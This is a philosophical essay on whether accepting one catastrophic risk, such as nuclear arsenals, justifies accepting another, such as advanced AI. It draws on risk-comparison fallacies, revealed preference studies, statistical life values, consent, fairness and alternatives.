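# Why tolerating one catastrophic risk does not license another

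## The argument from accepted risk

The argument from accepted risk is an inference from the dangers a society already lives with to the dangers it ought to put up with. It is an old move in disputes about technology, and it has come back with the debate over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill a large part of humanity, or all of it. In its barest form it runs:

1. Society accepts risk X.
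2. Risk Y is no larger than risk X.
3. Therefore risk Y is acceptable.

X is the precedent, a risk that people in fact live with and that someone cites for comparison. Y is the newcomer.

Suppose an AI company is about to release a new system. Its analysts think the system will add a one in 1,000 chance each year of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. They think the chance of a catastrophe on that scale from nuclear arsenals is one in 500 each year. Governments keep the arsenals, and most people get on with their lives. The company's executives conclude that they may release the system, since it is only half as dangerous as something everybody already tolerates.

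These figures are illustrative but not outlandish. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts see a 0.3% chance that AI will be involved in a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050, which works out at somewhat under one in 1,000 a year. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of the world's population, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

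The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gave the inference its usual name, the "sheer size fallacy", in *Fallacies of risk* (2004). He called the reverse inference, from a risk that society refuses to a larger one that it should also refuse, the "converse sheer size fallacy". Calling the argument a fallacy presupposes that it fails. Whether it does depends on what one adds to the two premises and on what "larger" means.

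### Probability, severity and time

*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists several technical meanings of "risk", including an unwanted event, the event's cause, the event's probability, and its statistical expectation value (roughly, the probability multiplied by the size of the loss). The useful definition for comparing risks combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes this definition from technical standards.

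A very small probability of catastrophe can still mean many expected deaths. When some people worried that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth, a group of physicists answered that the chance was below 2 in 100 million over the machine's ten-year life. The physicist Adrian Kent pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that this is about the chance that a typical American will die in a shark attack in a given year, a risk few people worry about. But a shark attack kills one person, while this disaster would have killed all six billion people then alive, so a chance of 2 in 100 million amounts to 120 expected deaths. Kent thought it clear that the collider would never have won political approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

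The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called this multiplication "absurd", but it is routine in the AI debate. The mathematician Timothy Gowers uses it in the opposite direction, to show the value of a small gain in safety. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he estimates that taking 0.1% off the probability of extinction would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

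Comparisons of risks need to state severity separately, because "catastrophic" covers a very wide range. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) sets the threshold at several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets it at about a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people, and reserves "existential" for harms from which humanity could never recover, including extinction. Mixing these definitions can make a comparison wrong by a factor of a hundred or more, even if the probabilities are right.

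An estimate of one outcome is sometimes reported as an estimate of another. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given an estimate of 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports it as the chance of human extinction, while Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports it as the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could mean something much less severe than extinction.

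Then there is time. A hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. If the rate h stays constant for T years, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that period is

1 − (1 − h)^T

For the toy AI system, with h at one in 1,000 a year, this comes to 1% over a decade, 2.5% over 25 years and 9.5% over a century. All four figures describe the same danger, so comparing an annual figure for one risk with a cumulative figure for another can give almost any answer. The collider physicists made a similar mistake when they concluded from their bound for a ten-year run that the machine would be safe to run for 500 million years. Kent objected that the bound is consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth during that time. If the true risk equalled the bound, the formula would give a probability of about 63%.

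Background risk is the risk already present before the new activity begins. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that a panel of AI models forecast an 8.5% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, and a less than 5% chance of AI killing around a billion people by then. Because the 8.5% includes catastrophes caused by AI, it can't serve as the background against which to judge AI.

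Even with the definitions settled, premise 2 is hard to support with the available estimates. Harford quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who considers a 10% chance of doom "not unreasonable" but adds that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". When analysts can offer only an upper bound on a risk, Kent's rule is to ask whether one would be happy to proceed if the true risk equalled that bound. For premise 2, this means taking the highest credible figure for the new risk and, by the same logic, comparing it with the lowest credible figure for the precedent, a test that few comparisons in the AI debate would pass.

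### From accepted to acceptable

An accepted risk is one that people live with, whether or not they chose it or would approve of it. An acceptable risk is one that people are justified in running or imposing on others, so calling a risk acceptable is a value judgement rather than a description of behaviour. Premise 1 is about accepted risk, but the conclusion is about acceptable risk, and the argument as stated does not connect the two.

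People can withstand many risks that they would never have agreed to. Nobody chose to live on a planet that asteroids sometimes hit. Companies accept risks whenever they act, often without saying how much would be too much. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a system and thereby accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone will use its instructions to acquire a biological weapon. The release shows that the company accepted the increase but does not establish that it should have. Koessler and colleagues use "risk threshold" for an explicit limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator is willing to accept. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) separates such a threshold, above which somebody must act, from risk tolerance, the amount of risk that a society or individual will withstand.

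To make the argument valid, one has to add three assumptions.

The argument works only if society was right to accept the first risk. If society should never have tolerated nuclear arsenals at a risk of one in 500 a year, their presence does not justify accepting any other risk. But once the argument starts from the claim that X is acceptable, it no longer needs premise 1. The fact that people tolerate X can still be evidence for that claim. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for inferring what people value from what they do. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the people concerned knew about the risk and could have done something about it.

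The argument also assumes that only the size of a risk matters. Otherwise Y could be smaller than X and still be unacceptable on other grounds, such as who bears it, who gains from it or what the alternatives are. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* gives a counterexample: it matters whether I endanger myself or somebody else to earn a fortune, even if the expected harm is the same.

The third assumption, and the easiest to miss, is that society would not have to bear both risks at once. Suppose the most a society should bear is 2.5 in 1,000 a year. The arsenals, at 2 in 1,000, are within that limit, and the AI system, at 1 in 1,000, would be too if it were the only danger. But the company is not proposing to abolish the arsenals, and the two risks together come to about 3 in 1,000, which is over the limit. The argument could therefore support replacing the arsenals' risk with the AI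 system's, but not adding the second risk to the first.

With these additions, the conclusion follows, and anyone who rejects it has to say which addition is false. All three could be true in a given case. For example, a regulator choosing between two designs for the same machine, with the same users and benefits, may reasonably prefer the one with the smaller risk and cite the other as precedent.

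### Three versions

The argument so far has been permissive, treating our acceptance of one risk as a reason to accept another. Kent encountered it among physicists as the "argument of dominant risk", according to which a new artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risks humanity already faces. Some defenders required it to be very much smaller. Others allowed comparison only with natural risks that nobody can currently avoid, which led to an "asteroid test" that people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed as a possible justification for the collider. Kent found that many thoughtful people considered some version of the argument reasonable, while many equally thoughtful people considered it entirely irrational. Kent agreed with the second group.

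The restrictive version reverses the inference, arguing that because we forbid X, we should forbid Y, which is larger. This form spread in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on keeping AI under control, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios observed that almost nobody would tolerate such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. At a constant rate, 10% over a decade is a little more than 1% a year, and extinction would kill everyone alive rather than one planeload of people.

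The restrictive version is logically the stronger of the two because it does not need the third assumption. If a risk is too large when added to all the others, a larger one is too large as well, and further dangers do not change that. The restrictive version still needs the other two assumptions in reverse, that society was right to forbid the precedent and that it did so because of the size of the risk. A risk can also be forbidden because its benefit is too small. Doctors would not prescribe a drug with a 10% death rate for a headache, but they might well prescribe it to patients who would otherwise certainly die.

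That last thought is close to an argument for speed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Considering only the interests of people who already exist, Bostrom concludes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. The comparison takes into account what happens to the patient without the operation, as well as the size of the risk. But its force still comes from a risk that most people already think it sensible to take.

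Critics of fast development borrow from accepted risks just as freely. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, as The New World reports, starts from the one-in-a-million annual risk of a nuclear meltdown that society accepts, suggests that we might accept an extinction risk from AI of one in 100 million, comparable to that from an asteroid, and then notes that some chief executives put the actual figure nearer one in 10. The gap is a factor of ten million. Russell has used a permissive comparison to set a limit and a restrictive one to show that the industry is far above it. (The meltdown figure is annual and the executives' figure comes with no period attached, but no plausible choice of period would close a gap of that size.)

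The version of the argument about rivals does not rely on anyone having accepted the risk. The reasoning is that other developers already impose this risk, so our taking part changes little. Russell describes the predicament behind this reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), he believes that the heads of the main AI companies want to disarm but cannot do so alone, because competitors would soon take their place and investors would remove them.

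This version of the argument compares the world with the company in the race to the world without it. Suppose that all developers together create a 5% chance of catastrophe over the next decade, and that if one of them stopped, the rest would take over its customers and the chance would fall only to 4.8%. The company's marginal risk, the difference it makes given what the others do, is 0.2 percentage points. Its absolute risk, the whole risk that its own systems pose after safeguards, might be 1% or more. An executive who quotes the first figure and a critic who quotes the second can both be right about the numbers. Unlike the permissive version, this argument can work even if the public loathes the existing risk and never agreed to it. It does require that rivals would behave in much the same way whatever the company did.

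The argument therefore depends largely on questions that an estimate of the new risk cannot answer. Does fairness or consistency require a society to treat equal risks equally, or do people who live with a danger accept it for reasons other than its size? How much danger do several risks create together when each is tolerable alone? Did people accept the old risks after considering them, or out of ignorance, habit and a lack of power to object? The toy system's risk looks small compared with that of nuclear arsenals but very large compared with that of airliners, so who gets to choose the precedent? And may a developer treat its rivals' conduct as fixed when they are treating its conduct the same way?

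## The case for treating equal risks equally

The argument's main strength is consistency. People who live with an old risk but refuse a new one of the same size seem to owe an explanation, and the danger of the new risk isn't enough of one, because the old risk is dangerous too.

People cannot insist on a life without risk. Each of us has roughly a one in a million chance of dying in any hour, or a little under 1% a year, according to Econlib, an economics website. In *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff (2006) points out that a speed limit of 10 miles an hour would nearly eliminate fatal road accidents, and that closing the mines would end injuries to miners. Nobody seriously proposes either. Safety requires giving up money, time and other things people want, and at some point every society declines to give up more.

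*Risk Within Reason* (Zeckhauser and Viscusi, 1990) argues that societies stop reducing different risks at very different levels, often for no good reason. Regulators often hold new technologies to stricter standards than old ones, and they control man-made carcinogens carefully while tolerating much higher levels of natural ones. This is partly due to status quo bias, which leads people to overvalue preventing any increase in a risk from its current level. Drug regulators also worry more about approving a harmful drug than about keeping a good one off the market, because the victims of the first mistake are much easier to count.

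On this view, treating new risks more strictly than old ones kills people, because a rejected technology might have displaced something worse. Nuclear power, for example, brings hazards but reduces those of fossil fuels. Zeckhauser and Viscusi also credit technological progress and rising living standards, rather than regulation, with most past gains in health. In Japan, the death rate of men in their late twenties fell by 64% between 1955 and 1975, while the country was rapidly getting richer. A society that applies this double standard may therefore pay more and end up less safe.

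### Starr's search for an accepted level of risk

If society has already made sensible trade-offs between risk and benefit, an analyst might infer them from its behaviour and apply them to new risks. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb and on commercial nuclear power, tried to do this in "Social Benefit versus Technological Risk" (1969). The paper made revealed preference a standard method in the study of technological risk. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) set out the steps of the method and repeated Starr's analysis on the same data.

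Starr assumed that national accident records are good enough to show consistent patterns in the deaths that accompany the public use of technology, and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to support predictions.

He then estimated the risk of death per hour of exposure and the benefit per person in dollars for a range of activities, and plotted one against the other. He estimated some benefits indirectly. For electricity, he asked how much national output would fall without it, and got about $1,000 per person, or almost a quarter of American output per person. He drew one curve for voluntary activities, such as hunting and skiing, and another for involuntary ones, which were motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Separately, he compared miners' accident rates with their wages.

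The voluntary curve lay about 1,000 times higher than the involuntary one, so Starr suggested that the public will accept voluntary risks roughly that much greater. Accepted risk also seemed to rise with about the cube of the benefit, both among the miners and across the wider set of activities. If that is right, doubling an activity's benefit makes eight times the risk acceptable.

Starr also found that as driving and flying became safer, more people took them up. By the time nearly everybody travelled by car, the risk of driving had levelled off slightly below the average risk of dying from disease. He thought this probably reflected a real social judgement about how much risk the benefit was worth, and suggested that people use the risk from disease as a psychological yardstick for other dangers.

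An engineer with a new technology could in principle estimate its benefit, note that the public would have no choice about exposure, and read the permitted risk off the curve. This is a quantitative version of the argument from accepted risk. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg described one application in a newspaper column in January 1970. Starr had counted four deaths a year for each large conventional power station. The example supposed that a nuclear accident would cause ten fatal cancers, so a nuclear plant would match the conventional station's death rate if it ran for two and a half years between accidents. Investors would insist on more safety than that, because they needed the plant to last at least 30 years.

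Lederberg thought these were "the wrong questions for risk analysis". Nobody knew whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500, and the count left out genetic mutations and injuries to unborn children. He also noted that he could pay for safer wiring at home, so his spending gave some indication of how much he minded the risk of electrocution. But he could buy no protection from a reactor short of emigrating, and he wasn't sure where he would go.

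Starr (1970) replied that he had not tried to establish or advocate criteria of social value, and that the example was meant to show how protecting an investment can require more safety than public opinion does. Six weeks earlier, he had called the paper a "tentative attempt" to express socially accepted levels of risk. But he later recommended limits. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* quotes his proposal that the upper bound on risk from nuclear power should match the normally accepted risks of routine living, about one death a year for every 10,000 people.

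Starr's data do not support a fixed ratio of 1,000, or any other number, between acceptable voluntary and involuntary risks. When Otway and Cohen fitted lines to his points, voluntary risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit and involuntary risk with about the sixth. Doubling the benefit would then justify 3.5 times the voluntary risk but 64 times the involuntary risk. The fitted lines also cross, so the ratio between the two risks changes with the benefit. The involuntary curve had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, without assigning it any benefit.

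Most of a miner's wage would be due even if the work were safe. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for this, the cubic relationship became roughly a straight line. They also showed that valuing electricity by the industry's output gives at most about $100 a head instead of $1,000, which under a cubic law changes the permitted risk by a factor of 1,000. The disease yardstick is just as weak, since Americans' real disposable incomes rose about fourfold while car travel was spreading, and people may have bought cars because they could at last afford them.

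Otway and Cohen accepted that choice and personal control are important in determining which risks people tolerate. This is the most durable of Starr's findings, and it is a problem for anyone who argues from the size of a risk alone. If people tolerate far more danger from skiing than from a power station, they treat equal risks unequally. An AI developer who cites the dangers of skiing or smoking is using the wrong precedents, because people choose those risks and nobody outside the company chose to be exposed to its system.

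Accident records are also an imperfect guide to people's preferences, because they show actual risks, while people act on the risks they perceive. A later survey tested Starr's assumption by asking people directly what they thought of the risks they lived with.

### Uneven prices for saving a life

Economists went on using revealed preference, but to find a price instead of a level. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* gives the standard calculation. American workers who face an extra one in 100,000 annual risk of a fatal accident earn about $61 a year more on average. Among 100,000 such workers, one can expect to die, and together they receive $6.1 million for bearing the risk. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It avoids the mistake with the miners, because it counts only the extra pay. (It still assumes that workers know roughly how dangerous their jobs are.)

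A price of this kind lets us check whether governments pay similar amounts for similar reductions in risk, and they do not. Zeckhauser and Viscusi report that protecting aircraft cabins against fire cost $200,000 for each life saved, while a 1979 rule on diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, in cattle feed cost $132 million, or 660 times as much. Viscusi's *The Value of Risks to Life and Health* gives a figure of $1.3 million for rules on side doors in cars. An American government study, ACUS's *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988), lists a rule on space heaters at $70,000.

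Some of this spread has mundane causes, though they don't justify it. The aviation regulator had traditionally valued a life at the victim's lost earnings, whereas regulators set food additive rules and air quality standards without considering cost.

*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) is the largest collection of such figures. It covers published estimates for 587 ways of preventing premature death in the United States, revised where possible so that the definitions matched. It uses the net cost per year of life saved, which gives more weight to saving a child than to saving a 90-year-old. The median intervention cost $42,000 per life-year. The median was $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for preventing injuries, and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances, almost 150 times the medical figure. Some interventions saved more money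 than they cost, and others cost over $10 billion per life-year.

A follow-up study looked at 185 of these interventions in more detail. One example, cited by the American think tank NCPA, was controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, which cost $2.8 million a year and saved at most one life per decade, or $5.4 million per life-year. Tengs and John Graham, her colleague at Harvard, calculated that moving money from the worst interventions to the best could save some 60,000 more American lives each year. If that is even roughly right, inconsistent spending on these risks leads to about as many deaths as a major disease.

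A careful defender might admit that the figure does not count lives that an existing budget was failing to save, because the collection covers measures that analysts had costed, whether or not anybody had adopted them. Money also can't be moved as freely as the calculation requires. If a regulator lets a factory off fitting a filter, the savings go to the factory's owners and not to a hospital. Even so, a gap of 150 to one is wide enough to allow for large corrections.

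The risks of rail and road travel in Britain are close substitutes. In the years Wolff describes, about six rail passengers died in accidents each year, compared with some 3,500 people on the roads. The rail industry had spent £585 million on equipment to stop trains colliding after passing red lights, at between £5 million and £20 million per life saved. A more advanced system would have cost close to £100 million per passenger's life saved. The official British value for preventing a death was then a little over £1 million, and some evidence suggested that the money already spent could have saved perhaps ten times as many people on the roads. After a crash at Hatfield killed four people, speed restrictions disrupted rail travel so badly that passengers drove instead, which by one estimate led to as many as five extra road deaths in the first month.

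Wolff calls this reasoning the "irrationality argument" and thinks it is less decisive than it seems. Spending more on rail than on road is inefficient if the only aim is to prevent deaths. But safety policy may also aim to reduce fear, for example, which would change the calculation. Defenders can reply that governments should correct false fears instead of indulging them. Wolff agrees that this sounds attractive but doubts that public information campaigns work well enough. He suspects that spending heavily on nearly useless safety devices could be the cheapest way to calm people.

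### Equal prices and equal levels

These studies show that it is wasteful to pay very different prices for the same reduction in risk, but not that risks of equal size should stay equal, or that a society that tolerates one must tolerate the other.

Suppose dangerous road junctions and an industrial pollutant each kill 100 people a year in some country. Preventing a death costs $1 million at the junctions and $20 million at the factories. The government has $84 million a year to spend, and could aim either to keep the two risks equal or to be willing to pay the same amount to prevent a death from either.

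| Policy | Spent on junctions | Spent on pollutant | Deaths left at junctions | Deaths left from pollutant | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal levels | $4m | $80m | 96 | 96 | 8 |
| Equal price | $84m | $0 | 16 | 100 | 84 |

Aiming at equal levels of risk results in 76 more deaths a year. A government that spends up to, say, $5 million to save a life wherever it can will fix the junctions and leave the pollutant alone. The pollutant will then kill more than six times as many people as the junctions do.

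The government tolerates 100 deaths a year from the pollutant because reducing it is so expensive. A road builder who wants to put back the old junctions might argue that the country should therefore accept 100 deaths from junctions too. But the high cost of reducing the pollutant is no reason to give up 84 lives that the government can save at the junctions for $1 million each.

In practice costs rise as the easy improvements run out. If C₁(x) and C₂(x) are the costs of preventing x deaths from each source, the government saves the most lives by spending until the next death prevented costs the same in both places:

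C₁′(x₁) = C₂′(x₂) = p

Here p is the price of preventing one more death, which is the same for both sources. If the prices differed, moving money from the more expensive source to the cheaper one would save more lives at no extra cost. The equation doesn't specify how many deaths remain from each source.

Defenders of consistent regulation say much the same. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Where Should the Money Go* states that an efficient allocation should spend similar amounts to save one life across programs. In *Risk Equity*, Viscusi defines fairness as equal trade-offs between risk and money and explicitly rejects defining it as equal levels of risk. The more recent *Promoting equity through equitable risk tradeoffs* examines the price that government policies place on reducing the risks of different groups.

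Not everyone will accept this account of fairness. People who live beside the factories might not be consoled to hear that their safety was too expensive, especially if the same few people bear the whole risk. Many regulators cap the risk to any individual before weighing costs. Such a cap qualifies the equal-price rule, but it doesn't help the road builder.

### What a common price asks of a new risk

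If every expected death is assigned the same price, p, a new activity has to pass two tests. First, its developer must adopt every safeguard that costs less than p for each expected death it prevents. Second, if r expected deaths remain, the activity's benefit must exceed p × r. An activity that is already tolerated and carries the same risk might pass both tests while the new one fails, either because the new one has a smaller benefit or because its developer has not adopted every required safeguard.

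The imaginary AI system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, so it causes 800,000 expected deaths a year. If longer testing would halve the risk, it would prevent 400,000 of those deaths. A regulator that values preventing each death at $6.1 million should demand the testing even if it cost $2.4 trillion a year. That value is an American one, probably too high for the whole world, and economists derived it from small risks to individual workers. But even at a hundredth of that value, the regulator should accept costs of $24 billion a year. The calculation does not include the risk from nuclear arsenals, which is twice as large in the example.

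The calculation measures risk by expected deaths, and Linnerooth-Bayer (1993) disagrees with Zeckhauser and Viscusi about this measure in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*. She compares three risks to a group of 1,000 people. In the first, each person separately faces a one in 1,000 chance of death. In the second, there is a one in ten chance that everybody faces a risk of one in 100. In the third, there is a one in 1,000 chance that everybody dies together. All three carry one expected death and give each person the same chance of dying, so people who care only about their own survival should pay the same to remove any of them. But people may reasonably dislike sharing a single risk with everyone else, or the possibility of losing everyone at once, and Linnerooth-Bayer sees no reason to dismiss such concerns as irrational. Anyone who shares them will want to pay more to avoid a catastrophe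 than to remove separate risks with the same expected deaths, which makes precedents such as road deaths even less useful to an AI company.

Defenders of consistency and their critics also disagree about how to treat uncertainty. Kent's rule was to judge a poorly understood risk by its upper bound. Zeckhauser and Viscusi object that analysts build more caution into some risk estimates than others, so regulators target the most uncertain risks instead of the largest. They would use the average estimate. If an activity has a 10% chance of carrying a 1% risk and otherwise carries none, its average risk is 0.1%, which is better than a known risk of 0.2%.

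They also argue that an uncertain risk can be better than a known one with the same average, because people can learn from it. For example, suppose one treatment cures half of all patients and a new one is equally likely to cure everybody or nobody. If two patients are treated in turn, a doctor should try the new treatment first and switch if it fails, which gives 1.25 expected cures, compared with 1 for the old treatment alone. This is a good argument for trying new medicines, but it works only if there is a second patient. A catastrophe that destroyed civilisation or killed everyone would leave nobody to apply the lesson.

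Averaging the estimates doesn't help a developer much either, because pessimistic estimates weigh heavily in the average. Someone who gives a one in ten chance to the view that AI carries a 10% risk of extinction already has an average estimate of 1%, even if every other view puts the risk at zero.

The argument still has some force when a regulator makes one technology spend far more than another to reduce the same kind of harm by the same amount. A reactor builder who must spend $100 million per life saved has a legitimate complaint if a coal plant is allowed to omit safeguards that would cost $1 million per life saved. Even then, the remedy might be stricter rules for coal. To show that the new risk is acceptable, the builder still has to say what the reactor would provide and what people would use without it. Zeckhauser and Viscusi likewise argue that restrictions on a risky activity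 should depend on how its gains and losses compare with those of its alternatives.

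## The objection that people accept options, not risk levels

Alternatives are also central to Hansson's case against the argument from accepted risk. In *Fallacies of risk*, he imagines someone who tells people to accept a chemical exposure because lightning is more dangerous, or a new technology because a meteorite is more likely to fall on their heads. Both comparisons may be accurate. But refusing the technology won't stop meteorites, so the choice is between the meteorite risk alone and the meteorite risk plus the technology's. Since the meteorite risk is the same either way, it gives no reason to accept the technology.

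Hansson concludes that a comparison can guide a decision directly only if it is between alternatives in that decision. A regulator considering a pesticide should compare it with other pesticides and with ways of protecting the crop without any. Suppose the pesticide would kill one person a year in a country where lightning kills ten. If another product protects the crop just as well for the same price and kills nobody, the regulator should refuse the pesticide. If the only alternative is an older product that kills five people a year, the regulator should probably approve the pesticide, even though its risk and the risk of lightning are the same as in the first case.

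On this view, "society accepts risk X" is usually a loose way of speaking. People accept a package that includes the risk, its benefits and other circumstances that matter to them. They live with some large risks because they have no choice, and with others because they value what they get in return. We can't conclude that they should accept a different package just because they accept one with a larger risk.

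Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues had made the same point in *Acceptable Risk* (1981). They treated acceptable risk as a decision problem, in which people choose among the available options, and the best choice depends on those options, the facts and people's values. So no single number can express the level of risk a society finds acceptable. A new option can also make an old one unacceptable without changing its risk. For example, a car without seat belts was a reasonable purchase when no manufacturer fitted them, but a poor one once belts were common.

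### The converse fallacy

The same reasoning counts against the converse fallacy listed in Hansson (2004), in which people cite a risk that society refuses as grounds for refusing a larger one. Suppose a regulator bans a food dye that kills one person a year, because a harmless dye looks just as good. It allows a water disinfectant whose by-products kill 20 people a year, because untreated water would kill thousands. Both decisions are sensible, and a campaigner who cited the dye ban as a reason to ban the disinfectant would be seriously mistaken.

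The comparison between advanced AI and an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing also leaves out the alternatives. Passengers would refuse to board partly because they could take another plane or stay at home. To apply the comparison to AI, critics have to show that humanity has a similar choice, such as developing AI more slowly or building less general systems that would provide much of the same benefit. Bostrom's comparison with surgery depends on the opposite claim, that waiting is fatal and no safer operation is available. The two sides disagree largely about what alternatives exist, and neither comparison provides evidence about that.

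### What the size of a risk leaves out

Conventional risk analysis adds up the expected harms and benefits to everyone. *Seven Myths of Risk* (Hansson, 2000) objects that this ignores whether the people who bear the risks are the ones who benefit. A polluting factory in Sweden might bring the country more benefit than harm, while its neighbours bear the whole health risk and receive only a small share of the money. Hansson also points out that mainstream economics does not endorse taking money from rich people to help a poor woman without their consent, yet risk analysis would let them endanger her health without her consent, as long as they gained enough from it.

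Consent can matter even when the difference in expected deaths is large. Hansson describes a gas leak at a chemical factory that only one repairman can fix. If the managers send him in, he has a 90% chance of dying. If they release the gas instead, 10,000 people nearby each face a one in 1,000 chance of death. The expected deaths are 0.9 if he goes in and 10 if they release the gas. Hansson argues that a rational manager might still refuse to send the repairman, because that would be unfair to him and violate his rights. Many people will think that sparing him this does not justify nine more expected deaths. But most of them would feel much better about sending him in if he had volunteered, even though that would not change the expected deaths in either case.

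Defenders of new technologies sometimes cite crossing the road, which is also voluntary, as a risk that everybody takes. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) replies that a pedestrian's mistake kills one person and doesn't spread, and that others may even learn from it to take more care. The paper calls it "an inappropriate ego trip" to equate risking one's own life with risking civilisation.

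Reversibility also matters, especially when the estimates might be wrong. Two pesticides might have the same expected harm even though one breaks down within weeks and the other stays in the soil for decades. If both turn out to be ten times as dangerous as toxicologists thought, a regulator could soon end the harm from the first by withdrawing it, but most of the harm from the second would remain. Hansson's *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* proposes taking unknown dangers more seriously when an activity is new, when its effects have no clear limits in space or time, and when it disturbs a complex system that may be impossible to restore. For example, Hansson thinks it would be reasonable to oppose releasing a modified earthworm that would replace the common one, even after biologists had answered every specific worry about it. Advanced AI is new and could have worldwide effects, so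 these criteria give some reason to treat it more strictly than an older technology with the same estimated risk.

Finally, we can't tell from the size of a risk whether there is a safer way to get the same benefit. The asteroid test, in the form Kent discusses, allows an artificial risk of extinction below about one in a billion a year. With eight billion people alive, that is up to eight expected deaths a year. Kent asks why the existence of one risk should justify taking another that is easy to avoid, even if the second is much lower. If a laboratory could get the same results from an experiment that endangers nobody, its managers should run that experiment, whatever the odds of an asteroid strike.

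### When one person may put another at risk

If size alone does not separate permissible risks from impermissible ones, something else must. Hansson presumes that people have a moral right not to have others endanger their health or property, and asks what can override that right. He calls this question the "exemption problem".

An absolute right not to be put at risk would make ordinary life impossible, because every driver slightly raises other people's chance of dying. Limiting the right to risks above some probability is not a principled solution. The philosopher Robert Nozick observed that the traditional theory of rights, which treats even the theft of a pin as a violation, has no way of choosing that threshold. Requiring everyone's actual consent would give each person a veto over their neighbours' cars and coal fires. Philosophers have also appealed to what people would agree to under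 fair conditions, but people with different attitudes to risk might agree to different things.

Hansson then tries a series of rules. One would permit any risk that is outweighed by a benefit to somebody, which would allow the factory to exploit its neighbours. Another would permit a risk only if it benefits the person exposed, which would stop nearly all traffic, since a pedestrian gains nothing from a stranger's journey. But the pedestrian gains from a system in which everybody may drive, and people can also gain from less direct exchanges. A woman who lives beside a factory may not use its product, but she may use something from a distant factory whose neighbours buy what hers makes.

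Even a system that benefits everyone can be unjust. Hansson imagines a society in which a lower class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society, while a protected upper class takes most of the gains. His final rule therefore requires fairness as well as benefit, and people may expose someone to a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

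If the victims of a catastrophe would be random, the AI system in the earlier example gives each person on Earth an added one in 10,000 chance of death each year. The company therefore has to explain why it may impose that risk on, say, a farmer in Malawi who has never used its products. The risk from nuclear arsenals does not justify this, because another danger to her does not compensate her for this one. Better medicines and harvests might justify it, if they are likely to reach her and she could not get them more safely.

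The rule is vague about where a "system" ends, which could make it far too permissive. If the system is modern technology as a whole, which has made most people much better off than their ancestors, then almost any single risk would pass. A better test is whether the system works more to the farmer's advantage with the new risk than without it. The rule is also hard to apply to catastrophes. People can accept a danger today in exchange for later benefits, but a catastrophe that destroyed civilisation would prevent most of them from receiving their share.

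### Two asteroid missions

Suppose astronomers find an asteroid that has a one in 50 chance of hitting the Earth and killing 800 million people. Governments can send a spacecraft to push it away, which would cut the chance to one in 1,000. Nothing else would work in time.

Some years later, a mining company wants to bring a similar asteroid into orbit around the Earth and extract its platinum. There is a one in 1,000 chance that the asteroid will fall and kill 800 million people. The company could instead mine the asteroid where it is, which would cost twice as much but endanger nobody on Earth.

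Both plans leave a one in 1,000 chance of the same catastrophe, or 800,000 expected deaths. The governments should go ahead, because their mission reduces expected deaths from 16 million to 800,000, protects everyone and has no safer alternative. The mining company should not, because it would be endangering everyone to save money. It could truthfully say that its plan is no more dangerous than a mission the whole world supported, but that would be a terrible argument for going ahead.

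A defender of comparisons might reply that the two plans are not equally risky in the sense that matters, since one reduces the total risk and the other adds to it. That is a good reply, but we can change the example so that it no longer applies. Suppose the asteroid contains the only known source of a metal needed for a drug that would save five million lives, and the company cannot mine it at a distance. The mining plan still adds a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, but it is now much easier to defend. We would still want to know who would receive the drug and whether the people at risk had any say.

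### Criticising inconsistency

Taken to an extreme, the objection would wrongly rule out all comparisons of risk across decisions. Nobody could then criticise a government for spending 150 times as much to save a year of life from toxic substances as from disease. Regulators could not set a general limit on risk either, because they would have to judge every case on its own.

Hansson sometimes comes close to this extreme. *Seven Myths of Risk* rejects the "technocratic dream" that the same standards should govern safety in every part of society. Traffic safety is part of town planning, for example, and workplace safety is part of labour law, so a uniform calculation would miss much of what is at stake. Hansson also denies that a general price for saving a life is a useful guide, since what people should pay depends on the circumstances.

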